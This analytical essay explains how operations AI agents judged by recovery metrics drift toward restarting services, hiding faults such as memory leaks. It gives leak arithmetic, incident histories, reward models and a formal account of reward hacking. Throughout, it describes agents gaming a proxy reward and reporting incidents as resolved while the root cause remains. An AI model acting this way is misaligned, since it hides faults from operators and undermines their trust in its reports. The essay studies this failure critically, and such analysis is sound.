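# How operations agents rewarded for fast recovery come to hide faults such as memory leaks

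## Operations agents, recovery metrics and Goodhart's law

An operations agent is an AI system that investigates failures in running software and can act on them, for instance by restarting a service or undoing a recent release. Companies use these agents to shorten outages and often judge the agents by how fast outages end. Suppose an alert fires because a service is running short of memory. The agent restarts the service, memory use falls, and the alert clears in three minutes. A day and a half later the alert fires again, because the restart did not fix the bug that uses up the memory. The agent restarts the service again, and the alert again clears in three minutes. Someone who looks only at recovery times sees two fast recoveries and no reason to look for a bug.

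The bug in this case is a memory leak, meaning the program keeps taking memory and never releases it. The wider pattern is symptom masking, in which an agent or a person repeatedly removes the visible sign of a fault but leaves the fault in place and harder to see.

### What agents read and what they may do

An investigation usually starts with an alert, a message that a monitoring system sends when a number crosses a limit. The agent then gathers evidence from metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as memory use or requests per second. Logs are time-stamped lines that a program writes as it runs. A trace records one request's path through the services that handled it. Many agents also read release history, configuration, source code and notes on earlier incidents. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026)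 describes cases in which an alarm triggers a small program that signs the alarm data and passes it to the agent. The agent reads firewall logs, network flow logs, routing tables and the record of recent account activity, then presents a plan for review.

An agent's possible actions change different things. A restart stops a program and starts it again. In Kubernetes, a common system for running services, this usually means replacing a pod, the smallest unit the system manages. Scaling adds copies of the service or gives each copy more resources. A rollback returns to an earlier release. An agent may also change a configuration setting or patch the source code. Restarting and scaling don't change the code, so neither can remove a bug in it.

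The customer decides how much of this an agent may do without asking. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running), which can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow, except deletions and commands on the credential store. It starts with read-only access, and the customer has to grant more. In Review mode the agent proposes a change and a person approves it; in Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, yet the response plans that customers write for incidents default to Autonomous. It also advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the patterns they consistently approve. A restart that clears the alert every time is very easy to approve, so customers who follow this advice will probably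 let the agent do it without asking.

AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026. AWS says the agent investigates incidents on its own and gives a root cause, mitigation steps and recommendations to reduce recurring issues. According to AWS's change log, *What's new*, the agent has since May 2026 detected when it repeats an identical tool call and tried something else. This may do little in the opening case, because AWS presents it as a remedy for failing actions, and a restart that clears an alert does not look like a failure. Since June the agent has also kept memories of past investigations, including recurring root causes for particular monitors, which ought to help more if an earlier investigation found the root cause. In December MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), a machine-written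 news item, listed a successor, AWS Ops Agent, as generally available.

Other makers released agents in the same weeks. Honeycomb (2026), which sells monitoring tools, announced agents that work from traces and link every finding to its source. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reported that NeuBird AI now uses its agent as incident commander and brings people in when human judgment is needed. This is the company's own account, given at a trade event where Stevens's outlet was a paid media partner.

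Google uses its own agent, AI Operator, as first responder to alerts. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, says the agent carries out mitigations alone for minor incidents, but a human must accept its proposals for critical operations.

Agents in the research literature generally have less freedom to act than those on vendors' product pages. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems by what each one did under evaluation. Fourteen only advised a human, six chose and ran their own read-only queries, and two could change the running system. Neither of those two came with a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. The survey left out marketing claims, so it is weak evidence about which permissions customers have switched on. It does suggest that vendors are offering write access before there is good public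 measurement of what agents do with it.

### From page to postmortem

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) divides an incident into four stages. The first is paging, when an alert reaches the engineer on duty. The second is mitigation, when the engineer stops the harm to users, often before anyone knows why the service broke. In the third stage, once the service works again, the team looks for the root cause and permanently fixes the underlying bug. The last is the postmortem, a blameless written review that assigns follow-up work to prevent a recurrence.

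A simulated outage illustrates how an agent can help at each stage. The agent matched the symptoms to a standard mitigation, a restart, and the engineer approved it. When the restart failed, the agent noticed that every other job in the same cluster was healthy, which suggested that the fault was in the service's own program or settings. It searched the recent changes and in under two minutes found a logic error in a configuration push. It then wrote a patch that reverted the setting and added a safeguard.

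If that restart had cleared the alert instead of failing, the mitigation stage would have ended in success, and the team would have needed its own discipline to go on to the root cause. When the fault is a memory leak, a restart does work for a while.

AI Operator's control loop stops at a similar point. After a mitigation, it waits for a set period. If the alert has cleared, the loop finishes; if the incident continues, the agent investigates again and forms a new plan. The agent does attempt a root-cause analysis before it acts, and Google grades its work against what human experts did in comparable incidents. But the loop, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe it, has no step to check whether anyone removed the cause after the alert clears.

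A fault, or root cause, is the defect that causes a failure. A symptom is a visible effect of the fault, such as high memory use, slow responses or an alert. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause a little more strictly, as the earliest condition in the causal chain that an operator could have acted on. In their example, a new release of a payment service stores objects in a cache that has no size limit. Memory fills up, payments slow down, the checkout service retries its calls, and the extra traffic slows payments further until the service misses its target. The alert is a symptom of the root cause, which is the release. Restarting a pod may bring response times down for a while, but rolling back the release removes the cause.

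A mitigation is an action that ends or reduces the harm of an incident, whether or not it removes the fault. A durable fix is a change that stops the fault from causing more incidents. A rollback works as a durable fix only until someone ships the same code again. A recurrence is a later incident caused by the same fault.

Mitigating first is reasonable. If customers cannot pay and a restart would let them, the restart should come before anyone reads source code. The problem starts when the mitigation keeps working, the fault keeps recurring, and the third stage never begins.

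### How teams measure recovery

A recovery metric measures how fast incidents end. The best known is MTTR, a mean taken over all the incidents in some period. If incident *i* starts at time *s*ᵢ and ends at time *e*ᵢ, then over *n* incidents

MTTR = ((*e*₁ − *s*₁) + (*e*₂ − *s*₂) + … + (*e*ₙ − *s*ₙ)) / *n*

The formula doesn't specify what counts as the end, and teams disagree about whether the R in MTTR stands for "recover", "repair" or "resolve". Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent documentation* expands MTTR as "mean time to resolution" and lists lowering it as one of the product's purposes. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas read it as "mean time to repair", which covers the full fix, and distinguish it from mean time to mitigation (MTTM), which covers only the time until the harm stops. Usage varies between companies, so the definitions below are typical ones. They give very different times for the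 first alert of the opening case.

| Measure | The clock stops when | First alert in the opening case |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to mitigation (MTTM) | the harm to users stops | 3 minutes |
| Mean time to recover | the service works normally again | 3 minutes |
| Mean time to resolve | the team or the agent closes the incident | 3 minutes, if a cleared alert closes it |
| Mean time to repair | someone has removed the fault | still running a day and a half later |

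The measure in the last row is the only one that reflects the leak. It is also the hardest to collect, because somebody has to establish that the fault is gone, while a monitoring system can time a cleared alert automatically. Google reports its gains in MTTM. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, giving engineers a machine-written hypothesis about the cause cut MTTM by 10%, and dashboards that an AI system assembles for each incident cut it by roughly 44% for the incidents they support. Reducing how long harm lasts is a benefit, and both tools help people investigate, but the paper gives no matching figure for how often the same fault came back.

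User-side measures track the service users receive. A service-level indicator (SLI) measures an aspect of service quality, such as the share of requests that succeed within 300 milliseconds. A service-level objective (SLO) is the target for an indicator, such as 99.9% of requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the team has agreed to tolerate. With even traffic, it equals about 43 minutes of total outage. Teams also set objectives for themselves. For example, Google's engineers typically have five minutes to acknowledge a page. Google also counts "Bad Customer Minutes", during which a service runs in a degraded state and uses up error budget.

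A recovery metric and a user-side measure often move together, so watching only the one that is easier to collect seems harmless.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Past data had shown a fairly steady relation between the money supply and interest rates, but it proved unreliable when policymakers tried to steer by it. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure is informative because it tends to move with the thing people care about. When people or machines are rewarded for moving the measure, they will find ways to do so without changing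 the thing itself.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone rewards in place of the outcome they want. Time until the alert clears is a reasonable proxy for a reliable service, since users suffer less when outages are short. In machine learning, the reward is a number that training pushes a system to increase. A company can create the same pressure without training by keeping whichever agent, instructions or settings produced the best recovery times. Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not want.

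Much then depends on the verifier, the check that determines whether an agent's repair counts as a success. If the verifier checks the alert after a few minutes, a restart passes. The leak in the opening case takes a day and a half to trigger the alert again, so a verifier that checks only the alert would have to wait at least that long to catch it.

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour towards what its proxy rewards. (Engineers also use "model drift" for a separate problem, in which a model loses accuracy because the systems around it have changed.) Retraining can cause drift, but an agent that stores and reuses its past successes may drift without it. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas hope to feed past postmortems back into the model to inform later investigations. This could teach the agent to diagnose faults or just to restart services, depending on what the postmortems record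 as having worked.

An agent can hide a fault without intending to deceive anyone. The process can look innocent, as in an illustrative incident that Microsoft published, apparently to advertise the product. An alert for high memory use fires on a production service at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds that memory use is at 94% and has been rising for two hours, sees no recent release, and recalls that a restart resolved a similar incident in January. It cites this evidence and proposes a restart. A person approves, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved.

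Every statement the agent makes is accurate except, possibly, the last. A leak could make memory climb steadily and trigger the same alert again, but so could growing traffic, and the example includes no step to distinguish them. The agent treats the earlier successful restart as a reason to restart again, though it could equally have been a reason to suspect that the January fault was still there. The engineer who approves the restart at that hour makes the same inference, and neither of them is hiding anything. It would be more serious if the agent had identified a leak and left it out of its report. To establish that, an investigator would need evidence of what the agent had found, such as its queries and recorded reasoning, because the restart looks the same either way.

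## How a restart hides a memory leak

A running program repeatedly requests memory, uses it and releases it. In a language such as C, the programmer has to write the instruction that releases each block, and memory leaks when some path through the code skips that instruction. Java, Go and Python have a garbage collector, which periodically frees objects that the program can no longer reach. Programs in these languages also leak when they hold on to objects they will never use again. The payment service with the unlimited cache, mentioned earlier, is a typical case. The collector can't free anything in the cache because the program can still reach it.

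The loss per request is often tiny. A service that handles 100 requests a second and fails to release about 186 bytes each time leaks about 64 mebibytes (MiB, 1,048,576 bytes each) an hour. In a ten-minute test, memory would rise by about 11 MiB, which is easy to mistake for noise.

### The leak in numbers

Suppose the service in the opening case runs in a pod with a memory limit of 4 GiB. It uses 1 GiB after it starts and leaks 64 MiB an hour, and the alert fires at 3.25 GiB. Memory that starts at *B* and grows at a rate *r* reaches a level *A* after

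*t* = (*A* − *B*) / *r*

Here that is 2,304 MiB divided by 64 MiB an hour, or 36 hours. The agent restarts the pod, memory falls back to 1 GiB, and the next alert comes 36 hours later. That makes 20 restarts in 30 days, ignoring the few minutes each one takes. If nobody restarted the pod, it would reach its limit after 48 hours, so the alert gives 12 hours' warning.

Many leaks grow with traffic because each request fails to free a little memory. If this one does, doubling the traffic doubles the leak to 128 MiB an hour, halves the interval between alerts to 18 hours, and shortens the warning to six hours.

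| Hours since start | Memory at normal traffic | Memory at double traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 GiB | 1 GiB |
| 18 | 2.125 GiB | 3.25 GiB (alert) |
| 24 | 2.5 GiB | 4 GiB (limit) |
| 36 | 3.25 GiB (alert) | |
| 48 | 4 GiB (limit) | |

A service usually runs as several identical pods, and a new release starts them all within minutes of each other. If they share the traffic evenly, they all reach 3.25 GiB at about hour 36 and, if nobody acts, 4 GiB at about hour 48. The pods that should cover for a failed one then fail at about the same time. The first failure can make the others fail sooner, because the remaining pods take over its traffic and leak faster.

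Frequent releases can hide the same leak without any alert. A team that ships new code every day also restarts its pods every day, so memory never passes 2.5 GiB. The first alert arrives when the releases stop, perhaps over a holiday, and there is no recent change to connect it to.

Users can feel a leak before the pod reaches its limit, because garbage collection takes up more and more of the processor's time. Suppose the service can fill all 4 GiB with objects, and the figures above count only objects that the program can still reach. If *L* is the amount of reachable data and *H* the total memory available, the program fills *H* − *L* between two collections, and each collection has to go through *L*. The share of time spent on collection therefore grows roughly with *L* / (*H* − *L*). That ratio is 1/3 after the start, 4.3 when the alert fires and 63 at hour 47. If collection took 0.1%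 of the processor's time at first, it would take about 1.3% at the alert and 19% an hour before the limit. Modern collectors don't go through everything each time, so the rise usually comes later than this. A restart at hour 36 spares users most of the slow responses and timeouts that the rise causes.

### How Kubernetes restarts a pod by itself

Kubernetes can restart a leaking service without an agent or an engineer. A pod contains one or more containers, which are packaged programs. The pod in the example has one container, with a memory limit of 4 GiB. According to Kubernetes' *Assign Memory Resources to Containers and Pods*, a container is not allowed to use more memory than its limit. When a container reaches its limit, according to Google Cloud's documentation, the kernel, the core of the operating system, first tries to reclaim memory inside the container. If it cannot reclaim enough,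 its out-of-memory killer terminates processes there. If the main process dies this way, Kubernetes marks the container as "OOMKilled" and follows the pod's restart policy, which by default starts the container again.

A liveness probe can cause a restart earlier. The probe is a repeated health check, often a small web request to the service. By default, Kubernetes runs it every ten seconds and restarts the container after three failures in a row. A service that pauses for seconds at a time to collect garbage can miss the probe's one-second deadline three times in a row. Kubernetes then records the reason for the restart as a failed health check, with no mention of memory.

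When a container keeps crashing, Kubernetes also waits longer before each restart, up to five minutes, and shows the status "CrashLoopBackOff", which engineers tend to notice. But it resets the delay once the container has run for ten minutes without trouble, so a leak that takes 48 hours to kill the container never triggers that status.

An agent that acts on the alert leaves even less evidence. It restarts the pod twelve hours before the kernel would have killed the container, so the "OOMKilled" mark, the clearest sign of a memory problem, never appears. If the agent replaces the whole pod, the new pod's restart counter starts at zero. An engineer who checks the service after a month and 20 such replacements finds a pod less than two days old, with no recorded restarts or out-of-memory kills.

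### What a restart clears and what it leaves

A restart destroys the contents of the heap, the area of memory where a program keeps its objects. It also ends the process's threads, empties its caches, closes its open connections and drops any requests still in progress. Restarts work mostly because they clear this state, which includes the leaked memory.

The heap is also the best evidence of the leak. Just before the restart at hour 36, leaked objects make up 2.25 of the 3.25 GiB in use, or 69%. An engineer who took a heap snapshot then would probably see within minutes which kind of object had piled up. An hour after the restart, leaked objects make up about 6% of the memory in use and are much harder to pick out. Unless somebody saved a snapshot before the restart, an engineer who starts looking after the alert clears will find very little evidence.

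A restart doesn't remove the bug from the code or undo anything the program had already written elsewhere. In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues injected faults into a copy of an online auction site and recorded how much they had to restart to cure each one. Restarting a single component was enough for most kinds of fault, including a leak inside the application. A leak elsewhere in the same process required restarting the whole process, and a leak outside the process required rebooting the machine. When the injected values were wrong but looked valid, such as two swapped user IDs, a restart often got the site serving again, but someone still had to repair the database by hand. The researchers call a return to service "resuscitation" and reserve "recovery" for a system whose data is also correct.

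Requests that have piled up in a queue outside the pod also remain after a restart. The new process has to work through them with empty caches, so it may be slow at first even if the restart looks successful.

Other faults build up in the same way. A program that opens files and never closes them eventually reaches the operating system's limit on file handles. One that doesn't return database connections to their shared pool eventually leaves every request waiting for a connection. A small clock error can grow for as long as a machine stays on. The US Army's Patriot missile system had such an error in 1991, and people died when it failed. Trivedi, Vaidyanathan and Goševa-Popstojanova write in *Modeling and Analysis of Software Aging and Rejuvenation* that restarting its computer every eight hours could have prevented the failure. A restart clears what has built up from any of these faults,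 but the buildup then starts again.

### The case for restarting first

Restarting programs on purpose is an established engineering practice with its own research literature. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed cleanly stopping a long-running program at the time of day when it is least busy, then immediately restarting it in a fresh state. They reported on the use of this method in AT&T's system for collecting billing data. The restarts counter what researchers call software aging, a decline caused by leaked memory and other leftovers that accumulate while a program runs.

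Huang and colleagues also asked when a planned restart is worthwhile. *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* (Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, 2000) generalized Huang's model. The program starts in a healthy state and later enters a degraded one. Someone then either repairs it after a failure or restarts it as planned, and either action returns it to the healthy state. The operator chooses how long to leave the program in the degraded state before a planned restart.

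Say a failure costs *c* and takes *a* hours to repair, while a planned restart costs *k* and takes *b* hours, with *k* and *b* smaller. Let *m* be the average time in the healthy state, *F* the probability that the program fails before the planned restart, and *S* the average time it keeps working in the degraded state. The long-run cost per hour is the average cost of one full cycle divided by its average length:

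*C* = (*cF* + *k*(1 − *F*)) / (*m* + *aF* + *b*(1 − *F*) + *S*)

Waiting longer raises both *F* and *S*. If the degraded program fails at a constant rate λ, then *S* = *F*/λ. The top and bottom of the fraction are then both linear functions of *F*, so the ratio either only rises or only falls as *F* goes from 0 to 1. The best policy is therefore either to restart as soon as the program degrades or never to restart it in advance. If the failure rate rises with time, the best moment to restart can fall in between. A memory leak fits this case well. In the running example, the pod has almost no chance of running out of memory in its tenth hour and is nearly certain to do so in its forty-eighth, so the best time for a planned restart is some way before the forty-eighth hour.

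The answer also depends on what the team wants to protect. Trivedi and colleagues modelled software that slows down as it ages while requests queue up behind it. In their numerical examples, the restart interval that maximized the share of time the software was available was much longer than the one that lost the fewest requests, and it lost a great many. Waiting for the queue to empty before each restart reduced the losses. The failure and slowdown rates were assumed, but the timing of restarts also matters for an agent that acts on alerts. If it restarts the example pod at three in the morning, the next alert comes at three in the afternoon of the following day, so every other restart lands in working hours.

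George Candea and Armando Fox of Stanford University took the idea further in 2003 with crash-only software, programs that anyone can safely kill at any moment and that always recover quickly. In the design Candea and colleagues describe, developers build the program from small, separate components and keep all important data in dedicated stores outside the program. When one component calls another that is restarting, the caller waits and tries again. A restart then loses little work, and the team can restart one component while the rest keep running, which the researchers call a microreboot.

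The auction site was built to test this, with 500 simulated users clicking through it. The researchers injected three different faults, ten minutes apart, which an automatic recovery manager handled. Restarting the whole process took about 19 seconds, and an average of 3,917 requests failed per recovery. Restarting only the faulty component or a small group of linked components took between 411 and 825 milliseconds, and an average of 78 requests failed.

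A microreboot causes so few failed requests that stopping to diagnose the fault can cause more. In one test, 102 requests failed in the first second of waiting, more than in an average microreboot. Mistaken restarts also do less harm. Forty-nine needless microreboots followed by a useful one would cause about 3,900 failed requests, roughly as many as a single process restart. Candea and colleagues conclude that an operator should try a microreboot first, even without knowing whether it will help.

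They also tested leaks by making the component that displays an item lose 250 KB on every call and another component lose 2 KB. Whenever free memory fell below 35% of the heap, a small service restarted components one by one until 80% was free. It recorded how much memory each restart released, and from the second round on it began with the component that had released the most. Over 30 minutes, 1,383 requests failed, compared with 11,915 when the service restarted the whole process each time. A developer can also use the resulting list to see which component to inspect. Replacing a pod doesn't provide this information, because it releases all the pod's memory at once.

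The gap would probably be smaller for a modern service that moves traffic to other pods before a restart. The researchers had also rewritten the site to be crash-only and picked leak rates fast enough to fit a half-hour test. Still, the reasons for restarting first don't depend on the exact ratio. A restart doesn't require the broken program to work correctly, it returns the software to the state its developers tested most, and it often works when the cause is unknown. Sometimes it is also the best option available. Dohi and colleagues point out that a team may not have the leaking program's source code, and Candea and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 80% of bugs that appear in production have no fix available at the time.

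I find nothing in this argument against restarting the example pod at hour 36, or for the twentieth time, but it doesn't justify leaving the cause unfixed. Candea and colleagues say that teams should still find and fix root causes, and they value restarts partly because recovery no longer has to wait for a diagnosis. Their recovery manager also notifies a human when it detects a recurring failure pattern, so that it doesn't keep rebooting forever. AI Operator's control loop, by contrast, ends once the alert clears.

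Quick restarts make it easier to put off the repair. The researchers estimated that a cluster of 24 servers could fail 683 times a year and still answer 99.9999% of its requests if it recovered by microreboot, but only 23 times if it recovered by process restart. They present this as a benefit, because software that is allowed to fail almost twice a day is easier to write. But a team could also leave a bug unfixed for years and still meet its targets.

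### Planned restarts and masked faults

The same nightly restart of the leaking pod can be rejuvenation or symptom masking, depending on what the team knows and has arranged. A team that plans its restarts knows that something accumulates, how fast, and what happens at the limit. The team chooses an interval that leaves some margin, monitors whether the interval is still short enough, and either assigns someone to remove the fault or records why nobody can.

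With a restart every 24 hours, memory in the example peaks at 2.5 GiB and the alert never fires. If traffic then doubles, the alert fires at hour 18, and the pod would reach its memory limit just as the next restart was due. A team that knows about the leak can work out why, but a team that has only inherited a nightly restart, perhaps one an agent set up months ago, may well respond by restarting twice a day.

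The line between rejuvenation and masking isn't always clear. Rejuvenation developed partly as a way to live with faults that nobody had found, and Candea and colleagues report that some of the largest US financial companies restarted their Java servers daily to recover memory and other resources. Presumably only some of those companies knew which bug they were working around. Restarting on a schedule is masking when nobody suspects a fault or is looking for one, even if the restarts run at a sensible hour.

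In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered planned restarts for the Boeing 787, requiring airlines to switch off all electrical power on each aircraft at least once every 120 days. According to the directive (Federal Register, 2015), laboratory tests had found that a software counter in the generator control units overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which sends the unit into a failsafe mode. If an airline had powered up the four main units together, all four would fail together and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. The directive doesn't describe the counter, but it was probably a signed 32-bit counter that went up a hundred times a second, since that would overflow after 248.6 days. The 120-day interval leaves room for error, because an aircraft that missed one power-down would still only reach day 240 before the next.

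The FAA called the power-downs an interim action while the manufacturer developed new software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required airlines to install that software within 12 months, and ended the power-downs for each aircraft once all six of its control units had it. Although the cause was known and lives were at stake, the new rule took effect almost three years after Boeing's first installation instructions, which date from December 2015.

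Going by the FAA's estimates, cost may be one reason an airline would not hurry to install the new software. A power-down takes an hour of labour, at $85. Installing the software takes $425 of labour, plus up to $1,360 for two other updates that have to go in before it or with it. The total of up to $1,785 would pay for 21 power-downs, or nearly seven years of them at 120-day intervals. An airline that compared only labour costs over a year or two would have kept switching the power off.

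Amazon's storage outage of 22 October 2012 began with an undetected memory leak. AWS (2012) traced it to a small data-collection program on the servers behind its Elastic Block Store, which provides virtual disks to customers. (AWS calls the program an agent, but it isn't an AI.) The week before, AWS had replaced a failed server that received this data. The new address didn't reach all of the company's internal name servers, so some storage servers kept trying to contact the old server. Each attempt leaked a little memory. The system was designed to tolerate missing data, so the failed connections set off no alarm. AWS monitored total memory use on each server, but storage servers normally use all their memory, so it was hard to set an alarm that would detect a leak.

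At 10:00 on the Monday morning, some virtual disks stopped responding. The system began moving work from the failing servers to healthy ones, but so many servers had run out of memory at once that it couldn't find enough healthy ones, and more disks got stuck. Engineers slowed these transfers at 11:10, and by 13:40 about 60% of the affected disks had recovered. The engineers still didn't know the cause, and AWS says the surge of automatic recovery activity made it difficult to find.

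The engineers identified the leak at 15:10, more than five hours after the first disks failed, and restored most of the disks still affected by freeing the memory that the collection program had taken. Nearly all the disks were working by 16:15. Like a restart, this restored service but left the bug in place. By the time AWS published its account, it had added an alarm for that specific leak and planned to start deploying a fix the following week. It was also changing its monitoring to track each process's memory separately, so that a server's total could no longer mask a small program's growth.

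## Why a reward for fast recovery teaches an agent to restart

When the alert in the running example fires, the operations agent can restart the pod or look for the leak. A restart clears the alert in 3 minutes. Suppose a lasting fix takes 120 minutes, because the agent has to take a heap snapshot, find the code that holds on to memory, patch it and ship a new release. The agent only has to do this once, and until it does, it has to restart the pod every 36 hours. Whether it learns to restart the pod or fix the leak depends on how its owners score it and over what period.

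### Two ways to score the same leak

Machine learning treats a choice like this as a decision process, in which the agent acts, the system moves from one state to another, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the goal of training is to find a policy that earns a high total reward. Two states matter here, one with the leak present and one with it gone.

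Suppose first that the agent loses one point for every minute an alert is open. It loses 3*N* points if it restarts at each of *N* alerts, and 120 if it fixes the leak at the first alert. The two losses are equal at 40 alerts, which take 60 days to occur. An agent judged over 30 days meets 20 alerts, so it should restart and lose 60 points rather than fix the leak and lose 120.

In general, if a fix takes *D* minutes, a restart takes *m* minutes and alerts come every *T* hours, the fix pays off after

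*H* = (*D* / *m*) × *T*

At double traffic, *T* falls to 18 hours and the fix breaks even at 30 days. At normal traffic, if only half of the agent's attempts find the leak, the agent needs two on average and the fix breaks even at about 120 days.

Many training methods also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step into the future. If γ applies once per alert, the total penalty for restarting forever is 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, or 3 / (1 − γ). This exceeds the penalty of 120 for fixing the leak only if γ is above 0.975. An agent that gives each alert 3% less weight than the one before it (γ = 0.97) will therefore never fix the leak.

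Now suppose the agent gains one point for each incident it resolves. Restarting earns 20 points a month and fixing the leak earns one. A longer period no longer helps, because over a year the restarts earn 243 points and the fix still earns one. The agent would therefore lose reward by fixing the leak.

A good engineer would do neither of these things. She would restart the pod, then find the leak while the alert was quiet.

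| Behaviour | Minus one per open minute, 30 days | The same, 90 days | Plus one per resolved incident, 30 days | The same, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart at every alert | −60 | −180 | +20 | +60 |
| Fix the leak while the first alert is open | −120 | −120 | +1 | +1 |
| Restart at the first alert, then fix the leak | −3 | −3 | +1 | +1 |

Under the first reward, a penalty on open minutes, the engineer's approach scores best once a second alert would have come. The penalty therefore teaches an agent to leave leaks alone only when the agent cannot keep working after the alert clears, or when the next alert does not count against it. Rewarding the agent per incident is worse, because it favours restarts even when the agent has all the time it needs.

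### How training leaves out the later cost

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, usually divides experience into episodes and adds up the reward within each one. For an operations agent, the obvious episode is a single incident. If the episode ends when the alert clears, the agent can't restart first and fix the leak afterwards. It scores −3 for a restart and −120 for a fix, and the next 19 alerts fall into other episodes. It would take 40 restarts to match the penalty for one fix, but each episode includes only one alert.

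In *E2E-REME*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used an environment much like this to train a model to repair microservice applications, which are made of many small services. The environment starts a real application and injects a fault such as memory saturation or network delay. The model receives the name of the faulty service and the type of fault, then writes a repair script. The environment runs the script, checks whether the fault is gone, and restores the application to its original state for the next run.

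The check uses only the metric tied to the injected fault. If the fault was a heavy processor load on service A, the check reads only service A's processor metrics. Zhang and colleagues count this as a strength because it makes the check fully accurate for the faults they inject, which are either present or gone. A restart makes a memory leak look fixed without removing it, and an environment that resets after each run would never reach the point where the leak triggers another alert.

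Incident records have the same gap. The monitoring system opens a new incident each time the alert fires. Unless someone links these incidents, one unsolved problem that sets off 20 alerts in a month appears in the records as 20 solved problems.

The agent also tends not to get credit for a fix. If it reports the leak to the developers and they ship a patch the following week, they get credit for the patch, while the agent's record shows an incident that stayed open for days or that it had to escalate. Nothing records the alerts that the patch prevented.

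### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal account of when a proxy can lead training astray. Let *J*₁(π) be the average total of the true reward that a policy π earns, and *J*₂(π) the average total of the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

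The proxy reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. For example, suppose policy π restarts the service at every alert and policy π′ fixes the leak. Anyone who wants a sound service prefers π′, but a reward of one point per resolved incident gives π 20 points a month and π′ one point.

A cruder proxy can avoid this. Suppose the agent earns one point for a month in which no pod runs out of memory. It earns the point if it restarts every time or fixes the leak, but not if it ignores the alerts. This proxy gives the agent no reason to fix the leak instead of restarting, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is such a proxy that neither scores every policy the same nor copies the true ranking.

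The guarantee no longer holds if the agent may also choose at random. Suppose the true values are 0 for ignoring the alerts, 5 for restarting and 10 for fixing the leak. A policy that fixes the leak 99% of the time and lets the pod crash 1% of the time has a true value of 9.9, nearly twice that of restarting. But its proxy score is 0.99 and restarting scores 1, so the proxy ranks restarting higher because attempting a fix carries a small risk.

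By the main theorem, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The same holds when considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. Total reward is a linear function of those coordinates, so it rises steadily in one direction. If the proxy and the true reward rise in different directions, some step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. There is always a policy at the end of such a step if every mixture of policies is allowed, but there may not be if the agent can choose only from a short list.

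Training may not find the harmful policy even when the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because it also counts excellent policies that score badly on the proxy, which training would be unlikely to find anyway. This concern matters little here, because the harmful policy is restarting the pod, which every operations agent knows how to do.

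*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as what people did before. An agent that keeps restarting the leaking pod is then hacking its reward only if the engineers before it did better. If those engineers had also restarted the service for years, the agent's behavior would not count as reward hacking, even though the leak remained.

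### Drift through reinforcement learning

The most direct route to drift is training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used this reward:

*R* = success + 0.1 × structure + 0.1 × execution + 0.5 × efficiency − 2 × unsafe

Success is 1 if the check passes and 0 otherwise. The next two terms score whether the script is well formed and runs without errors. Efficiency rewards short reasoning when the repair succeeds, and the agent loses two points for any unsafe action. If the efficiency score runs from 0 to 1, a restart after short reasoning can earn up to half a point more than a repair that took a long investigation.

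In the training method, group relative policy optimization, the model attempts the same failure several times, and the group's average reward is subtracted from each attempt's reward. Attempts that score above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. Suppose the model attempts the leak alert eight times, and the reward counts only success, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In four attempts it restarts the pod, and all four pass. In the other four it looks for the leak, and two pass. The average reward is 0.75, so each restart scores +0.25, while the attempts to find the leak score −0.25 on average. The next round will contain more restarts. Once all eight attempts are restarts that pass, each scores zero, and nothing in the training pushes the model back towards diagnosis.

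The method improves what it rewards. In the easier cases on a demonstration web shop, this stage of training raised the share of successful repairs from about 35% to 87% and cut the average repair time from 264 seconds to 36. Many of those repairs may be complete, since the injected faults are simple and the model already knows which service is at fault. Zhang and colleagues don't break the repairs down by type of action, so their results don't show whether the model restarted services more often after training.

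A later stage continues training the model after deployment, using engineers' corrections. An engineer writes a better repair only when the model's repair fails, and the model learns to prefer the engineer's version. A restart that clears a leak alert counts as a success, so no engineer writes a better repair and the model never learns one.

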